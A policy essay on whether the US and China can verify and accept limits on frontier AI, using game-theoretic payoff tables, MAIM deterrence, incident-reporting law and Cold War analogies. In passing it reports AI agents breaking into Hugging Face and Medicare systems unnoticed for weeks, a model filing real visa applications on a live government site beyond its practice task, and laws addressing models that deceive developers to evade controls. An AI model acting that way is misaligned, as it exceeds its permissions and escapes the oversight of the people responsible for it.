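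Few people have been working on these checks. In 2024 funders granted 4.1 million dollars for research on one family of monitoring devices, about the price of 130 H100s. Researchers were still cataloguing the options in 2026, when *How to Catch a GPU* classified ways to verify and enforce AI agreements. The supply-current measurements on the H200 are more useful progress, because other engineers can test them by trying to fool them.

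American and Chinese engineers could do some of this work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that verification may be one of the safer subjects for joint research. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it until 1990, after agreeing on how to measure the explosions.

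An AI version could be small. Each country would set up a few hundred chips, train an unimportant model on some days and run ordinary work on others, and let the other country's engineers use their instruments to guess which were the training days. Neither side would have to reveal a valuable model, and both would learn how often the instruments were wrong.

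## Whether rival governments have reason to accept limits

Better instruments only help governments that want a limit, and it isn't clear that either Washington or Beijing does. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants to keep the American lead and talk about narrow risks. Some strategists favor threatening to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the others through AI, while others want the United States and China to slow down together. Chinese commentators suspect that American proposals for limits are meant to hold China back.

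### The race as a game

A simple game with invented numbers shows what these camps disagree about. Two governments each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to build the most powerful AI they can or to restrain themselves. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government that is choosing.

| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This government restrains itself | 10 | 0 |
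| This government races | 6 | 2 |

A government that is sure the other will hold back should hold back too, because 10 is better than 6. If it is sure the other will race, it should race, because 2 is better than 0. Usually it can't be sure. If *q* is the probability that the other will hold back, then holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 2. Holding back is the better choice when *q* is above one third.

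Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 6. Racing is then worth 10*q* + 2, which is 2 more than restraint whatever the value of *q*. A government would therefore break the agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

Game theorists call the version with 12 a prisoner's dilemma and the version with 6 a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, the governments need only enough confidence in each other, which inspectors can provide by showing that neither is cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty large enough that a government would expect to lose by cheating, as in the earlier calculation of how often inspectors must catch a cheat.

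Between these versions, the confidence a government needs rises quickly. *q* must be above one half if racing alone is worth 8, and above two thirds if it is worth 9. At 10, the government is indifferent even with complete confidence. Much of the argument about whether Washington can trust Beijing is therefore about how much a lone winner would gain.

### Keeping the lead

Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", including the American defence budget, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes his conclusion: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

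That month he told a congressional committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", and that keeping advanced chips from other countries was very important, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. After the Shenzhen summit, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

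Bessent still sees a use for talks, provided they don't slow American companies. Before the September session, Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that companies in both countries "police themselves", according to a Reuters report cited in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. VOA reports that McGuire, the former National Security Council official, also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

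In the game, Bessent's stated reason for racing means that *q* is close to zero. If he is right, racing is the better choice in both versions. His remark that nothing else would matter concerns the value of restraint when the other side races. If that value is −10 instead of 0, a government needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that the other side will hold back before restraint is the better choice, even when racing alone is worth only 6. So a leader who is terrified of falling behind can sincerely prefer joint restraint and still choose to race.

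President Trump gave a different reason in September, saying that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A verified Chinese pause would answer Bessent's objection but not this one, because a leader who values the lead for itself might keep racing after the other side stopped. Trump's vague promise of joint guardrails in November suggests he may be open to persuasion.

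It is also doubtful that the United States can keep its lead. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that Chinese developers tend to match the best American systems some months later, and that export controls only delay China in developing very powerful AI. They add that ten times as much computing power produces much less than ten times the performance, so the leader can't pull away just by buying more chips. They want Washington to keep competing while cooperating on catastrophic risks. If they are right, racing without cooperating is worth less than Trump seems to think, because the loser would soon catch up.

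### Threatening a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to react violently to a rival that tries to win outright. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They are concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the researchers' sense, not the Trump administration's. A country that had ASI to itself might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, so they think no great power would let another build it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

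*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how deterrence would work. A government would spy on its rival's projects, watching above all for "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. It would say in advance how it would respond, and if the rival continued, it would carry out increasingly severe sabotage, starting with spies and hackers and going as far as missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat credible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and most AI companies have poor security.

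Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas a government following MAIM would sabotage a rival's AI system before it was finished. The victim might never learn who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who carries it out.

The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less valuable. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 if sabotage fails and 2 if it succeeds, and sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. Racing alone is then worth an average of 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust dilemma.

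The result depends on how much a racer loses to sabotage. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, argues that an attack wouldn't hurt a determined rival enough to stop it from racing. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues similarly argue that a government that loses its project to sabotage ends up roughly where it would have been if it had stopped voluntarily. If so, sabotage leaves the racer with a payoff of about 10 instead of 2, and it has nothing to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racer would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that the other side could keep escalating. This is reasonable, but it means that MAIM deters best when the threat goes well beyond wrecking a few computers, which is also when it is most dangerous.

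Abecassis also worries that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so experience can't settle the disagreement. The trigger is also becoming harder to recognise. According to the Center for American Progress, a leading developer has already said that AI is helping to automate the development of its successors. A spy would have to judge when human researchers no longer contributed anything that mattered.

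*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, rivals would be left with only missile strikes to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask governments not to secure their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But the two governments also want to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which requires better security.

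Secret sabotage would make an incident channel less useful. If a data centre failed during a crisis, its owners would have to work out whether an enemy, a software fault or their own AI system had caused the failure, and they would have little reason to believe a denial from the rival government.

MAIM could still lead to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary governments would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and that the fear of sabotage would push them towards inspections. A government has good reason to allow inspections if it expects its rival to bomb facilities the rival can't inspect.

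### Slowing down together

Joint restraint has gained some unexpected support from within the AI industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the Center for American Progress. They did not specify a method. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a verifiable mechanism as soon as possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

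The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments need self-interest, not mutual trust, to accept limits. It proposed five results for the September dialogue: an emergency line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on how to control AI, and a statement by the two presidents. The governments agreed on an incident channel and a date for further talks. They published no definition, made no declaration about research and issued no joint statement on slowing down.

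The research proposal might benefit a side that follows it even if the other does not. If American laboratories published their methods for controlling AI and Chinese developers used them, Americans would be safer from Chinese accidents. Acting alone would then be worth more than 0, unlike in the table. However, the think tank assumes that these methods give nobody a lasting competitive advantage. Companies may disagree, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

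### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most systematic case for joint restraint. It argues that the assumptions of people who want the United States to race make the race self-defeating. It does not try to prove that ASI is near or that it would be decisive.

Katzke and Futerman begin with the premise that the first country to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage. This is true only if AI improves too suddenly for rivals to keep up or intervene, and if ASI can overcome nuclear deterrence. Both conditions are uncertain. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, for instance, doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. If the premise is false, the countries lose their main reason to race to ASI, but much of the argument against racing also fails, and they can go on competing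 in the ordinary way. Katzke and Futerman accept that a general technological lead is a separate goal. Their argument still applies to Bessent, who seems to accept the premise when he says that nothing else would matter.

They also assume that governments are well informed, act rationally and put their survival first. Those traits alone don't lead to restraint, as one of their examples shows. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement changes the decision only if it reduces the Chinese risk below 10 per cent. A more optimistic government that put its own risk at 1 per cent would need an agreement to reduce the Chinese risk below 1 per cent, and few inspectors could promise that.

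The next premise is that a race could bring war, because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent might first attack the leading country's data centres or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman note that advocates of racing give rivals reason to worry, as when Amodei called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly went to war.

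Players in a war game risk nothing, though, and real leaders who put survival first would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power. They might try to steal the technology instead. The paper also allows that a rival may not attack if it thinks it can still win the race, which fits McGuire's description of China today. In that case war may be less likely, but each side has less time to spend on safety.

Loss of control is the premise that matters most to many supporters of a slowdown. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. They argue that it becomes likelier if AI improves suddenly, because developers have little time to test their methods of control, and that developers in a race are tempted to use even less. This argument is convincing, but it shows only that the probability is higher than it would otherwise be, and at the end of the discussion they call it high. If the risk rose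 from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, it would be terrible for humanity, but a government that expected to lose everything by coming second might accept it.

The last danger they describe is that whoever controlled ASI could overpower everyone else at home, including Congress and the courts. This is a strong reason for citizens to oppose a race, but a weaker one for a leader who expects to control the ASI. It also deters the Chinese Communist Party less, because the party already faces few checks on its power, although Xi might well fear the officials who ran the project.

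Katzke and Futerman treat war, loss of control and the concentration of power as three barriers that a winner would have to get past. The claim that the winner also loses depends on how likely it is to fail at one of them. Suppose a clean victory is worth 20 and failure at any barrier is worth 0. If the chance of getting past each barrier is 70 per cent, the chance for all three is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. Racing alone is then worth about 6.9, and restraint is the better choice when *q* is above 39 per cent. If the chance at each barrier is 80 per cent, racing alone is worth 10.2 and restraint is never the better choice.

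Changing the estimates by ten percentage points, a difference nobody can measure, is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion. A different attitude to power can also reverse it. If each chance is 70 per cent but the leader doesn't mind holding absolute power, only two barriers are left. Racing alone is then worth 9.8, and restraint makes sense only if the leader is more than 90 per cent confident that the other side will also hold back.

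Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma and use much more favourable numbers. Joint restraint is worth 10, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two, but only this order fits their explanation.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice when *q* is above one ninth. The threshold is low mainly because racing alone is worth only 2, a value that advocates of racing dispute.

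Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that verification need not be close to perfect. They expect an ASI project to be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need enormous data centres and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. They acknowledge that more efficient or distributed training would weaken this argument. Inspectors may also find no clear line between a commercial model and a step towards ASI, because companies sell frontier models as ordinary products and use the income and experience to build stronger ones. Katzke and Futerman also think the fear of war might be enough to enforce a treaty. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose something similar, although the two papers argue from different starting points.

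The paper's argument refutes the view that racing is a safe way to win. It doesn't show that governments are in a trust dilemma, because that depends on probabilities the paper deliberately leaves open.

### How an equal limit looks from Beijing

In late August 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for talks, which the Center for American Progress quotes in translation. Washington would have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition and show that any rules bound American companies equally. CCTV also floated jointly testing, and possibly regulating, AI abilities that could cause serious harm. This suggests that Beijing objects less to limits in general than to limits designed to preserve an American advantage.

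The think tank considers the condition about American companies mostly met, because several US states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits. But the audits don't start until 2028, and the federal government's own framework for assessing models is secret, so Chinese officials could reasonably disagree.

American policy gives China other grounds for suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* says the aim was to stop China from training frontier models, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Victor Gao, of the Center for China and Globalization, told a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according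 to NDTV Profit. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but his position is easy to understand.

In the game, the country in second place may value joint restraint less than the leader does. If joint restraint, which would hold China in second place, is worth 5 to China instead of 10, then restraint is worth 5*q* and racing is still worth 4*q* + 2. Racing is then better however much China trusts the United States. Restraint could be the better choice only if an agreement were worth more than 6 to China.

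Whether governments would accept a limit also depends on its form. Suppose China is a year behind. If both countries halved their speed, China would need two years instead of one to reach today's American level. A fixed ceiling on new models would let China catch up, and Trump would probably see that as giving away the lead. The United States could make restraint more attractive to China by selling it more chips, but Bessent counts the chip restrictions as part of the lead he wants to protect.

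China has its own reasons to want limits, however. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, thinks the Communist Party fears that an uncontrollable system, most likely from an American company, could cause chaos and threaten its rule. This is an inference, though Xi's repeated calls for human control are consistent with it. Brundage and Werner would build on that interest by having the United States assure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the party's authority. They warn that without this assurance, China might cut corners on safety or rush to build a giant data centre. But the assurance would be a declaratory commitment, and chip restrictions announced just before a summit make it harder to believe.

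### Whether talks help without limits

Even talks that set no limits can change a government's choice by changing what it believes about the other side or the danger. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that Americans can influence China by honestly showing what they have observed and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

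A government would like its rival to believe that AI is dangerous and to slow down, so general warnings may sound like a trick. That is probably one reason for CCTV's first condition. Evidence that embarrasses the country presenting it seems a good choice because it is harder to dismiss, especially if Chinese engineers can check the details.

In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe an unofficial visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. Over six days, the three Americans presented ways to monitor AI systems and spot early signs of loss of control. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, and they argue that working together on such risks is not a concession. They work for organisations that promote this kind of dialogue, so their optimism isn't surprising, but their visit required very little of the United States.

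Sceptics think talks mostly waste time. ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, written after the 2023 summit, quotes Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama. She met her Chinese counterpart twice a year and pressed for crisis arrangements. She recalls that the Chinese side asked for concessions on issues such as Taiwan in return, and argued that safety measures would encourage the United States to take more risks. Her claim that China was never willing to discuss such measures is too strong, since the two militaries had agreed on a telephone link in 2008. But her account shows that regular meetings can go on for years without changing either side's position.

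Talks could also do harm by making a government too confident that the other side will restrain itself. Suppose the real chance of restraint is 20 per cent, but friendly meetings persuade the government that it is 50 per cent. In the version of the game where racing alone is worth 6, the government will choose restraint and receive 2 on average, whereas racing would have brought 2.8. A public that hears about the talks may also assume that somebody is dealing with the problem.

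So far, there is little sign that the talks have given either government false confidence. No second session followed the one in Geneva in 2024. Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons six months later, but there is no evidence that the Geneva meeting produced it. In September 2026, on the weekend the two governments published their plans for a dialogue, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports. Bessent warned before Shenzhen that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times.

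The evidence of delay is more mixed. Under the 2025 trade truce, Washington had agreed to hold off new technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of critical minerals, according to The Business Times. Someone who thinks chip controls protect the American lead would see that as a drawback of keeping good relations. But the truce didn't stop the November restrictions, and no verified limit on AI was close enough to agreement for talks to have delayed it. The talks have probably done a little good and very little harm. Their value will depend on whether engineers from the two sides start to exchange facts that each can check.

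### What would change each position

New evidence about loss of control and about the size of the lead should affect all four positions. The table lists findings that would weaken each one.

| Position | Finding about loss of control | Finding about the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead | Developers cannot reliably stop or correct their strongest systems | China matches each American model within months, whatever chips it can buy |
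| Threaten sabotage | A system can escape before a rival learns that the project exists | AI gains decisive power in days, or never gives one country decisive power |
| Slow down together | Methods of control keep working on much stronger systems | One country could win quickly enough to avoid a war |
| Refuse a limit that favours the leader | An AI accident does serious harm in China | China catches up, or loses hope of catching up |

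The last entry includes two opposite findings because a country close behind has the most to lose from a limit. China would have more reason to accept one if it drew level, since an equal limit would no longer keep it in second place, or if it fell hopelessly behind, since almost any limit on the United States would then help it. However, Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with no hope of competing might prefer a preventive war.

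The incidents of 2026 are some evidence about loss of control, because they show that developers can go days or weeks without noticing what their agents are doing. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after their incidents and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, so the incidents don't show that people would be unable to stop a much more capable system. They should somewhat reduce confidence in Bessent's position, but they don't refute it.

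Estimates of America's lead over China vary widely. Trump says it is a year or more. The Straits Times describes China's open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, as nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the price. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of training on the answers of American models, and a lead that shrinks through copying may return if the copying stops. The two governments could measure part of the gap by running the same tests on the models each country has released. They would still have to guess at each other's secret systems, where a decisive advantage would probably appear first.

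## What leaders cannot decide for companies, armies and other states

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. One can reasonably argue this because each president commands a large army and can put heavy pressure on his country's AI companies. If both concluded that restraint was in their interest and agreed on its terms, everyone else who matters might have to go along.

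For a bargain between two leaders to work, they must learn of a danger in time, and their subordinates must carry out their orders. The bargain must also outlast the leaders, and their two countries must be able to prevent a catastrophe on their own.

### How a government finds out

A president's knowledge of AI incidents depends largely on what companies have to report. The rules vary widely.

| Place | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
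|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services or, in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours after concluding that an incident has happened | An office in the state's financial regulator |
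| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| China | Operators of networks that suffer a serious incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | The cyberspace regulator, or the industry's own authority and the police |

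California's deadlines come from SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and is reproduced on the legal website CounselStack. The law covers only a few kinds of incident. A developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights if it causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins, so OpenAI could argue that neither met these conditions.

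The EU's code has more useful categories. A developer that signs it should send a first report within two days of learning that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If an agent broke into a hospital network in Paris, the five-day limit would plausibly apply, but the developer would report to European authorities, not to Washington or Beijing.

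China's reporting deadlines, which took effect in November 2025, are the shortest, but they apply to the operator of the damaged network. A Chinese hospital would have to report an intrusion by an American AI agent within hours. A Chinese developer whose agent entered an American hospital would have no equally clear duty under the same rules. Beijing might therefore be slow to learn of harm that a Chinese company had caused abroad, which is the information a warning system mainly needs.

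The American and European deadlines start when the company discovers an incident or concludes that one has happened, so they would not have shortened the 54 days in which nobody noticed the Medicare break-in. California may pass its reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, so a report to the state office may never reach federal officials. The office's first annual summary for the state legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

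The federal government still relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies in November 2026. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies are also supposed to ensure that their models don't hack other systems unintentionally. But each company can choose its own auditor, and the four layers don't include a deadline for reporting incidents to the government. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it only "morally binding".

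In October, the president's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it gave Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, the job of designing a process. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice version failed to load. Three federal agencies also published practices for handling incidents, but these are voluntary too. Immediate disclosure is a tighter deadline than California's 15 days, but it means little until somebody defines an incident and sets a penalty for hiding one.

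### Orders that went astray

A leader who knows about a danger still needs other people to act. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way to end it peacefully, but three events that neither had ordered could have prevented that.

An American U-2 spy plane left Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole. The northern lights hid the stars that its pilot, Charles Maultsby, was using to navigate, and he strayed over Chukotka, in the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters went to protect him, carrying nuclear-armed missiles because of the Cuban missile crisis (Michael Dobbs, *One Minute to Midnight*, 2008). Maultsby got home safely. Kennedy remarked that there was always somebody "who doesn't get the word", and Khrushchev wrote to him the next day that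 the Soviet Union could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Over Cuba, Soviet air-defence crews shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals could not reach their commander on the island and gave the order themselves. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to bomb any site that shot down an American plane, but Kennedy decided to wait.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships in the Atlantic dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Washington had told the Soviet government that it would use such charges as signals, but Soviet submariners later said the notice never reached them. According to one officer's account in Svetlana Savranskaya's *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005),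 the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other veterans doubt this account.

The crisis still ended the next day, partly because Kennedy didn't retaliate for the lost aircraft. These events also support having a hotline, because leaders who can't control every officer need a quick way to explain an officer's actions.

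Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether people are obeying. In September 2015 President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it counted about 60 active break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

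The accord may have contributed to this fall, but FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and pointed to several other possible causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and centralising their hacking, and the United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, and some analysts thought that the hackers had become better at hiding. The hacking may also have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose contractors were more careful. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that China was violating the accord.

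If reorganising the army caused the decline in hacking, Xi had more control over his hackers than sceptics thought, even if he wasn't using it to keep a promise to Obama. An AI bargain would be similarly hard to judge, because fewer reported incidents could mean that developers were being careful or that they had stopped reporting.

A leader's own ministers can also delay an order. Drawing on six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 Trump approved action against the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China, and that each time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department did nothing. After the November meeting, Lutnick allegedly offered to develop options, although his colleagues told him that the president had already decided. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury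 Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and wouldn't immediately comment on the other claims. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* adds that the United States had put no new names on its main trade blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

Trump may not have cared much whether Lutnick obeyed. On 16 November the White House finally made Commerce act. Hours later, Trump said he understood both positions and would make a decision, according to Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división*. A foreign government can't easily tell a disobedient minister from an undecided president, and would be unwise to rely on the order in either case.

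### Who has to agree at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the legislators, ministries and companies whose support he needs at home. The leader's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the set of deals that these groups would accept. Two leaders can make a deal that both can deliver only if their win-sets overlap.

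Suppose the American and Chinese presidents are negotiating how many surprise inspections each country must accept in a year. Congress wants at least 12, and China's security services will tolerate at most 15, so any number from 12 to 15 would work. If a new Congress insists on at least 18, no number works, even though neither president has changed his mind. A leader who has already signed may then be unable to keep his word, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. But a small win-set, the range of deals a leader's own side would accept, can also help him negotiate. If Congress wanted at least 14, Trump could truthfully say he can't accept 12, so each side has a reason to exaggerate its difficulties at home.

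The legal form of an agreement affects how easily a later government can undo it. An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents can make many other agreements on their own authority, and their successors can usually end them the same way. Obama treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment and didn't submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it less than three years later. The arrangement of September 2026 is at least as easy to abandon, because it consists of two governments' separate summaries of what they agreed.

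A treaty on AI would need 67 Senate votes if every senator voted. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so even a united party would need 11 Republicans. A treaty also isn't permanent. Trump left the INF Treaty without a Senate vote after giving the required six months' notice. The main advantages of a treaty are that the other side gets notice before a withdrawal and that politicians from both parties have already accepted the terms. Xi needs no comparable vote and has no term limit, but he is 73 and can't bind his successor.

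In November 2026, Trump's cabinet was divided over China. Bessent, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted tighter controls on chips than Lutnick did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Bessent's side won on 16 November, when Commerce issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, Mint reports. Trump said one camp wanted friendship with China and the other wanted "a blowup", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*. Four days later, Bessent told CNBC that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

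Beijing's main partner in the AI talks is therefore also the man who pushed hardest for the new restrictions. American officials say chip controls aren't up for negotiation, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that China would certainly raise them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thinks the split gives Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with Trump himself, according to The Straits Times. That may be sensible for now, but it makes any bargain depend even more on Trump, whose term ends in January 2029.

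Congress could disrupt a bargain sooner. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for strict controls on high-end chips. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says Congress may restrict chip exports even before the new members take their seats. If Trump had promised Xi more chips in return for a limit on AI, such a law could force him to break the promise.

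### Danger from other countries

Companies could still get around a bargain between two countries by working in a third. A growing number of companies in Southeast Asia have given Chinese firms access to advanced American chips, according to the Hindustan Times article. In response, the November rule adds licensing requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If Washington and Beijing capped training only on their own territory, companies could train larger models in the same Southeast Asian data centres. The two governments could apply the cap to their companies worldwide, but inspectors would then need access to buildings in countries that had not joined the agreement.

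Open-weight models are a harder problem because nobody can reverse their publication. Once a developer has posted a model's weights, anyone can copy them and train away the safeguards. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. That month, according to SiliconANGLE, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The gap between these scores doesn't convert directly into months. But if open-weight models keep following the best models this closely, two leaders who kept a dangerous ability out of public hands would probably gain months rather than years.

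Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Xi could in principle stop many new ones from being released. But the Center for American Progress says that China has made openness central to its global AI strategy. Some experts thought that Xi hinted at possible restrictions in his speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, met resistance from American technology companies, and exempted the models from its testing framework.

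Software can also act faster than two governments can talk. The hotline messages of June 1967 took a median of 16 minutes to reach Johnson. An agent that tried one password a second would make 960 attempts in that time. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Before any official could have called a meeting, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover.

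### What two leaders can still do

Supporters of a two-leader bargain have good answers to some of these objections. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and most of them are American or Chinese. They depend on even fewer suppliers, mainly Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Other governments control some of these suppliers, but those governments often do what the United States asks. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, largely because of American pressure. Two leaders may therefore need the help of only a handful of other states.

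Leaders can also compel companies at home. In 2026 the United States used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress. In November 2020 Chinese authorities stopped the financial company Ant Group from going ahead with what would have been the largest share sale in history, two days before trading was due to begin.

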